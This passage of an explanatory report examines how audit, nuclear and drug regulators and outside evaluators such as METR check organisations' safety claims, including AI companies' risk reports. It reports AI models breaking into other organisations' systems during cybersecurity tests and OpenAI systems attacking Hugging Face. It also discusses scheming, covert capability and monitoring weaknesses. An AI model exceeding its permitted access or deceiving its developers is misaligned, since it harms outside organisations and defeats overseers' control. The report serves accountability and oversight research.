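The random selections are more useful for estimating the overall rate of faults. Inspectors picked 24 Deloitte audits at random across 2024 and 2025 and found no Part I.A faults in them. But even if 12% of all Deloitte's audits had faults that inspectors would recognise, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample this small.

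### Why the rate fell to 8%

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
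| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the regulator became more lenient. By its calculations, there was a one in 14,000 chance that the fall from 20% to 8% was random variation, and recent trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

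The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. Firms can challenge a draft report, and the board can remove findings before publication. The reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated May 2026, but the one on EY is dated two months later. The article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

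But an acting chair of the PCAOB reported improvement in preliminary results in 2025, before the new members arrived. A low rate is also less unusual than the recent figures suggest, since the four largest firms had a combined rate of 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters. At Deloitte, inspectors chose as many audits for risk, and as many at random, in 2025 as in 2024, so a change in that mix can't explain the fall there. Better audits probably account for some of the improvement, but outsiders can't tell how much without the draft reports, which the law keeps secret.

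This is the same problem as with a falling stop rate at an AI company, even though the PCAOB publishes far more detail. Its descriptions help readers understand the faults it reports, but not the ones it leaves out.

### Criticisms that stay private for a year

Part I of a PCAOB inspection report covers individual audits. Part II covers weaknesses in how the firm controls the quality of its work, such as the way it trains staff or rewards partners. The PCAOB can publish the Part II criticisms only if the firm fails to correct them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released additional parts of two earlier reports because a firm had not fixed its problems in time.

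This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, and perhaps to be more open with inspectors. But a reader who sees no Part II criticisms can't tell whether the firm had none or corrected them in time. The PCAOB also replaces the names of audited companies with labels such as "Issuer A", so an investor in one of these companies can't tell that the fault concerns its accounts.

In November 2024 the PCAOB sent the SEC a rule that would have made large audit firms publish figures on matters such as partners' involvement and staff workload, experience and training. Readers of AI review counts lack similar figures on how many people review each case. The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025). It wanted to be sure that the SEC's new leadership would support any final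 version, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). It kept the idea on its agenda at the time. A September 2026 update from the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, mentions concerns that such figures may have limited value outside discussions with a company's audit committee.

The House of Representatives passed a proposal to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate dropped it. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It is now reconsidering how it inspects firms and reports the results, with advice from a council of outsiders that it launched in May 2026.

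### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

The NRC combines figures from plant operators with its own inspections. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began nationwide in 2000, operators reported quarterly figures on events such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and leaks of cooling water. The NRC rated each figure green for normal performance, or white, yellow or red for increasingly serious problems.

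NRC inspectors, some of whom worked at the plants full time, checked these figures against plant records. They also inspected the plants and rated their findings using the same four colours, based largely on how much a fault raised the risk of damage to the reactor core. Plants with only green results received the standard programme of inspections, and those with worse results received extra inspections.

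The NRC published the colours and most of its inspection reports, with the plants named, but withheld details of security weaknesses that could help an attacker. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also evaluates plants but keeps the results confidential.

In early 2002 the indicators for Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, were green, and the NRC regarded its operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. That March, workers repairing the steel lid of the reactor vessel found a hole more than 15 centimetres deep. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and boric acid in the water had eaten away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

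The leak was too small to change the leakage indicator, which stayed green unless leakage reached half the limit in the plant's licence. A much slower leak could corrode the lid for years. The other indicators measured things like pumps and shutdowns, which the corrosion had not yet affected.

NRC inspectors missed the problem too, though rust had been clogging filters inside the building and workers had found boric acid on the lid and in the air coolers. In 2004 the GAO concluded that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion and that its inspectors had known about some of the deposits without recognising what they meant.

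FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In 2001, after operators found cracked nozzles at similar plants, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time and overstated how complete its earlier inspections of the lid had been. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

Readers could not have learned much about this kind of fault from green indicators, because a plant with the fault could have them almost as easily as a sound one. Similarly, an AI company that tracks how often its model refuses harmful requests might see good figures while a different kind of fault develops.

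After the discovery, Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC rated the corrosion red and ordered operators of similar reactors to inspect the bare metal of their lids and test the nozzles. It also improved its inspectors' training and guidance on boric acid. In 2006 it changed the oversight process to give more weight to safety culture, including whether staff report problems and managers act on them.

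### The three systems compared

| | Drugs | Accounting | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the account | The FDA writes the refusal letter; the company writes its own press release | PCAOB inspectors, with a response from the audit firm | Operators report the indicators; NRC inspectors write the findings |
| What is counted | Refusals, and the reasons for each one | Inspected audits with serious gaps in evidence | Shutdowns, equipment failures, leaks and inspection findings |
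| Are individual findings public? | Mostly, with redactions and interruptions | Faults in audits are, without clients' names; criticisms of the firm's quality controls usually are not | Mostly, except for security details |
| Who verifies | FDA reviewers examine the company's trial data | Inspectors check the auditors' papers; the SEC oversees the PCAOB | NRC inspectors check the operators' figures |
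| Penalty for false statements | Prosecution for lying to the FDA; lawsuits for misleading investors | Fines and bans for auditors who mislead inspectors | Fines and prosecution |

These penalties can be large. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. The next year, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. Juries later convicted two former FirstEnergy employees.

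But the penalties apply to false or misleading statements, and a company can often leave out bad news without making one. Most of the omissions that Lurie and his colleagues found were probably legal. Investors can sue over an omission that makes the rest of an announcement misleading, but they first have to know what the company left out, and for the 61 refusals they would have needed the letters to find out.

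## Checking AI companies' reviews from outside

No regulator publishes anything about AI companies' reviews comparable to the FDA's refusal letters, but in 2026 a few independent groups read unpublished documents at AI companies and reported what they found. In an outside check like this, someone the company doesn't employ examines its reviews with access to more than its public statements. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done several. In three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that year, it agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the company's argument.

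### METR's review of a "low" rating

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its previous report had rated the risk "very low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without someone noticing. It also argues that known misalignment would do little damage, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. These claims partly support one another. For example, weak monitoring matters less if the models can't act covertly.

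Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing its comments.

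Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training against misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

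That last doubt makes the "low" rating much weaker evidence. Suppose the methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk is low and 50% of the time if it is higher. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, so the rating would raise a reader's belief that the risk is low from 50% to about 66%. If the methods produced a "low" rating only 5% of the time when the risk is higher, the same rating would raise that belief to 95%.

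After reading the withheld examples, the reviewers thought one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't have made this correction, and those who assumed the withheld examples were neutral would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also affects how long its conclusion stays valid. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model could raise the risk even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would leave this out. The reviewers had to trust the internal report because they didn't examine the records behind it.

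### What access brought to light

Anthropic found one fault while preparing records for METR. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of such tests.

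Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and the missing transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, from which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

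The figure of 141,000 was presumably accurate, but readers couldn't learn from it that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic's staff, not METR's evaluators, found the fourth incident, because they had to organize their records for someone else. This suggests that an outside check can be useful before the outsiders have read anything.

METR also learned more about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

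The public statement was true on that indicator. But a reader told only that the figure was below two might reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, so "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Faster AI research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and Anthropic has an early warning threshold for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

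In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found a simpler mistake in part of the evidence, a survey of how people used the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the sample was too small anyway. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

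### A safety case read from public documents

Reviewers can also find faults without special access. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined it. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months.

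Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. Google reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do that, and its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns. They then divided the argument into claims, reasoning and evidence, and searched each part for "defeaters" (doubts that would undermine it). They also worked out for themselves how a model inside Google might cause harm, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion.

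Some of the gaps the reviewers found were missing definitions. Google's paper didn't define "severe harm", so they set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. The paper said the case covered "internal deployment" but didn't make clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory it might use.

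The reviewers also found gaps in the reasoning. Google had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and had labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive comparison. As counterexamples, they cited two incidents that required no stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad code release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

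These counterexamples are imperfect. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, while Google's argument concerned a model deliberately acting against its developer. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage, so a hostile model might need less stealth than Google assumed.

The reviewers also wanted to know when the case would stop being valid. AI companies try to make their models better at some of the abilities that Gemini lacks, according to the case, because those abilities make products more useful. The case should therefore state what change in a model's behaviour would make it invalid.

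Because the reviewers worked from public documents, they couldn't answer some basic questions. Google clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research. They also didn't have the hazard analyses that engineers in other industries normally prepare, so they couldn't know whether Google had done any.

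Some of the gaps may therefore be in the paper and not in Google's work, since a missing definition could be in an internal file. But the problem with Google's claim about human oversight doesn't depend on any internal file, and anyone can examine it. The reviewers could find this problem because Google had published an unusually explicit argument, which they praised. A company that published only a count of its reviews would have given them almost nothing to analyse.

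### The terms for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company while remaining employees of another organisation. The main reason for the arrangement, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model shortly before release. They couldn't examine the procedures meant to catch problems, or earlier versions of the model, which might already do harm while the company used them internally. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, notes that an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

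Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. This is a clear improvement on the October misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

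A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and the table compares the terms for two of these organisations with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | six people, ongoing | a team for six weeks from early December 2026 | six people for four months |
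| Access | employee-like, including internal tools | a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Publication | no veto by Anthropic | no results about models that only OpenAI uses | two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

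Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

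The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found a problem in a model that OpenAI hadn't released, the board committee would learn about it but the public wouldn't. A company's internal-only models may also be its most capable.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They are valuable because readers can otherwise mistake a missing finding for a clean result.

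METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one of OpenAI's largest training runs and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will probably learn less from it than from the other three assessments.

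In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said OpenAI's programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

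OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. But an employee who has seen reviewers overruled may not want to speak if the company will know about the conversation. The Bing test in India became public largely because former employees spoke without asking permission.

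### Can a company choose its own examiners?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

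Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Both have daily access, but only the bank supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers. METR can publish its opinion that a model is unsafe, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to release the model.

METR's record is the best reply to Gyges. METR has written that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that an important threshold may have been crossed, and that it couldn't publish much of what it saw. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write all of this. METR also took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

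That record doesn't fully answer the objection. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful under a system in which factories neither chose nor paid them. Evaluators who refuse payment remove only one of these influences, because Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whom to admit. Friendship or the hope of another invitation may also lead an evaluator to avoid an awkward line of inquiry without realising why. Readers could look for this by comparing the evaluators' access requests with the questions they answered.

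### Evidence the public can't see

METR spent eleven weeks studying research speed at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

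Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up their work. This concern is reasonable, especially if faster progress is the danger under investigation. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by describing what is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged five of Anthropic's redactions individually. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text. From such statements, a reader who trusts METR can at least tell which conclusions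 rest on hidden evidence.

A shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix than a lack of access. The review of Google's safety case took about four person-months and covered one argument about one model. If each of Microsoft's 2,500 generative AI cases needed that much work, outsiders would need more than 800 person-years to check one year's reviews. Most of those cases are probably simple, but evaluators will have to choose a small share to check. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

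### Four levels of assurance

Outside checks range from reading one document to spending months inside a company, so "audited" can mislead just as "reviewed" can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of highly capable models. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

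At AAL-3, auditors would leave even fewer of the company's statements unchecked. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. Neither level is feasible yet, and both need further research.

On this scale, METR's October review seems to fit AAL-1, since it relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote. The later study of research speed, which used interviews and internal data, comes closer to AAL-2 but covers only one subject. Neither could rule out deliberate deception, so METR's agreement with Anthropic depends on the assumption that Anthropic's records are honest.

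Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted it. The scale is still useful because evaluators who use it must explain how much they took on trust. The proposal recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and AI companies, and answer to a body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It suggests that specialist organisations audit together when no single auditor has enough expertise.

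Audit findings should also have an expiry condition, because a change to a model or its software can make them misleading within days or weeks. METR's October conclusion especially needs one because it depended on what the models couldn't yet do.

### Following a procedure and having one that works

A company can also have its own internal auditors check its reviews. These auditors are not part of the team they examine, and they can look at every file without a confidentiality dispute, but they share an employer with the people they are checking.

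*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve got 0% for internal audit. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies could score much higher by copying their peers. One that adopted the best practice from each would have scored 54%.

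The ratings measure what companies have written down. A large company may well have an audit department that its safety framework doesn't mention, and another may promise audits and never carry them out. The 0% scores show that those seven companies have published no promise that outsiders can hold them to.

Even a regular internal audit might check only whether staff followed the procedure. An auditor could confirm that every release had a completed review with the right signatures, even if the reviewers had missed half of the serious faults. The FBI's lawyers similarly confirmed that field offices had carried out their accuracy checks, but didn't analyse the errors those checks had found.

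Both kinds of check would help with a case in Anthropic's August report. The company disclosed that it had previously overlooked an eleven-month gap involving a classifier, which is software that screens for dangerous content. Auditors reviewing procedure could check whether the classifier was running everywhere it should have been. To find out whether it worked, someone would also have to send it dangerous requests and count how many it caught.

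A procedural check is also only as demanding as the rule it uses. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, so an evaluator who found that safeguards were late might now have no broken rule to cite. The 34% score predates this change.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic's costly safety measures far outweigh the decisions its critics list. In return, the new policy requires risk reports every three to six months (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The public has learned a good deal from METR's reviews of those reports. But the reviews describe the risk after Anthropic has made its decisions, and they don't replace a promise to stop.

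### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each turned part of this voluntary system into law. Their rules cover the most capable models and the most severe risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act.

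| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | a safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | a safety framework | summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks |
| Report to government | serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | serious incidents within 72 hours | the full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
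| Outside assessment | not required, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | not required | independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements and missing reports. In the EU, the European Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. Under the AI Act's timetable, its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

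The EU code is the only one of the three that calls for outside assessment, and a company can skip it if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. The shortage of experts could therefore become a legal excuse. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider". The penalty could even encourage developers to make vaguer promises. Mowshowitz wonders whether this is why Anthropic avoided firm commitments in its new policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a compliance framework that is separate from its main policy and weaker.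 Amodei defends that framework on grounds of flexibility too.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In October 2026, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law.

None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish how many internal reviews it held, what share of releases they covered, or how many releases they stopped. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false count of ordinary product reviews would probably fall outside SB 53's ban on misleading statements, unless the company had used the count to support a claim about risks of that size.

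## Writing a review disclosure that can be checked

Without waiting for a law, companies can publish their review coverage, overrides and outside checks, and customers and investors can ask for them. Much of the information probably already exists in launch software, review logs and fault reports. The table lists nine fields that, published with a review count, would let readers check it. A dishonest company could game any of them, so each needs its own evidence.

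| Field | False impression it removes | How a company could game it | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and entry rule | 500 reviews means 500 products | Split one release into several cases, or exempt awkward products | The written rule and a log with one numbered entry per case |
| Releases that needed a review, and those that got one | A large count means few gaps | Call a launch a "test", or review it afterwards | Dated launch records from another department |
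| Outcomes by severity | Reviewers often stop dangerous products | Rate a case as severe only after refusing it | Risk ratings that predate the decision |
| Conditions imposed and met | A conditional approval means someone fixed the problem | Set easy conditions, or let the product team confirm its own work | Test results from outside the product team |
| Time and staff per review | Someone studied every file | Average a few long reviews with many short ones | Time records, and the number of cases that software cleared |
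| Overrides | The reviewers' advice decides the matter | Press reviewers to change their advice before they record it | Dated first advice, and private interviews with reviewers |
| Escapes | Approved products have no serious faults | Downgrade faults, or stop counting early | Outside fault reports matched to releases |
| Changes in definition | A higher count means more reviewing | Change the definition and publish only the new total | Last year's figure, recalculated |
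| Who verified the figures | Someone independent checked them | Ask a friendly examiner to check only the arithmetic | The examiner's own account of its access, payment and findings |

### Getting the definitions and the list right

Listed American companies face similar expectations for business figures such as daily active users. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2020), the SEC generally expects a company that publishes such a figure to define it, explain how it is calculated, and state why it helps investors and how managers use it. If the method changes, the company should consider explaining what changed, why, and with what effect, and recalculating earlier figures. The guidance concerns one part of a company's financial reporting, so it may not cover a number in a separate safety report. Readers could still ask how managers use a review count, because a count that nobody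 inside the company uses to make decisions may exist mainly for publicity.

The entry rule should cover models that only the company's staff use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have required a review during those weeks.

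Coverage is easy to overstate because a review log contains only the releases that somebody submitted. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) describes how auditors handle the same problem in financial accounts. To check that recorded sales happened, an auditor picks entries from the accounts and looks for the invoices. To find sales missing from the accounts, the auditor has to start from a separate record, such as a shipping log, and trace each shipment to the accounts. An examiner of AI reviews should similarly start from launch records and, for each launch, look for a review that ended before the first use. Comparing the dates would also expose a case like the Bing test in India.

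Overrides are probably the hardest field to verify. If a manager persuades a reviewer to change "refuse" to "approve with conditions", the final record contains no override. The log should therefore keep the reviewer's first written advice as well as the last. Neither version would show a conversation that took place before the reviewer wrote anything, so an examiner also needs to speak to reviewers without their managers present.

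### "500 reviews" as a one-page disclosure

Suppose an invented company, Hazel, reports that it "completed 500 AI safety reviews in 2025". A complete disclosure could begin with these figures, sorted by the risk that Hazel assigned to each release before considering safeguards:

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 60 | 140 | 300 | 500 |
| Approved unchanged | 10 | 70 | 270 | 350 |
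| Approved with conditions | 35 | 62 | 28 | 125 |
| Refused | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Withdrawn because of the review | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Releases that needed a review | 50 | 142 | 338 | 530 |
| Released after a completed review | 47 | 132 | 298 | 477 |
| Released without one | 3 | 10 | 40 | 53 |
| Coverage | 94% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| Reviewers' hours | 4,800 | 2,100 | 300 | 7,200 |

The rest of the page would explain them:

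| Field | Hazel's statement for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unit | One review is one final decision on one planned release. Resubmitting a release does not add to the count. The 500 reviews concerned 310 products. |
| Entry rule | Every AI model, product or feature needs a completed review before anyone outside its development team uses it, including other employees. |
| Missing reviews | Sorting software wrongly exempted 41 of the 53 releases. Managers knowingly launched the other 12 without a review. |
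| Conditions | Reviewers set 300 conditions. Testers outside the product teams confirmed that 270 were met, teams missed 18, and 12 are not yet due. |
| Staff | The hours equal four full-time reviewers. People read 260 files. Software cleared the other 240, all low-risk. |
| Overrides | 55: the 53 releases without a review, and two high-risk releases that the chief executive allowed after reviewers refused them. |
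| Escapes | By 31 March 2026, serious faults had appeared in three of the 475 approved releases, one high-risk and two medium-risk. Hazel will update this figure twelve months after each release. |
| Change in definition | The 2024 report counted 620 review meetings. On the 2025 definition, the 2024 total would have been 430. |
| Verification | An outside examiner, paid by Hazel, compared launch records with the review log. It read all 45 high-risk approvals and 60 of the other 430, chosen at random. It found one serious failure, the high-risk escape above, and none in the random sample. Reviewers caught 17 of 20 test submissions with planted faults, missed two, and recognised one as a test. The tests are not among the 500 reviews. Hazel refused one of the examiner's requests, for a lawyer's advice. |

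The four outcomes add up to 500. Reviewers approved 475 releases, all of which went out during the year. The chief executive allowed two more, so 477 releases followed a completed review. Another 53 went out without one, for a total of 530.

A reader can now see that the original sentence was true, but that a person read only 52% of the files. The number of reviews also grew by about 16%, from 430 to 500, although the two published totals would have suggested a fall from 620. In 50 of the 60 high-risk cases, the reviewers set conditions, refused the release, or led the team to withdraw it, so they evidently made a difference to many of the riskiest products.

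The page also shows that five of the 50 high-risk releases, or one in ten, reached users without the reviewers' approval. Three had no review, and two went ahead against the reviewers' advice. The one-in-ten figure may be the most important number on the page for a hospital or bank deciding whether to buy from Hazel.

None of this shows that Hazel's products are safe. Hazel chose the risk ratings, and one failure in a very capable model could matter more than hundreds of good decisions about minor features. But the page is much better evidence about the reviews than the original sentence was, because a lax company would struggle to get the same results from an honest examiner. Hazel may look worse than a competitor that publishes only "500 reviews", simply because the competitor has disclosed less.

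### What 60 clean files can establish

An examiner who reads a random sample of files can put a limit on how often reviewers approved something they shouldn't have. If a share *p* of all the files contain a serious failure, the chance of finding none in 60 random files is:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If 5% of the files had serious failures (*p* = 5%), the chance of a clean sample would be about 4.6%, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. After a clean sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 5%.

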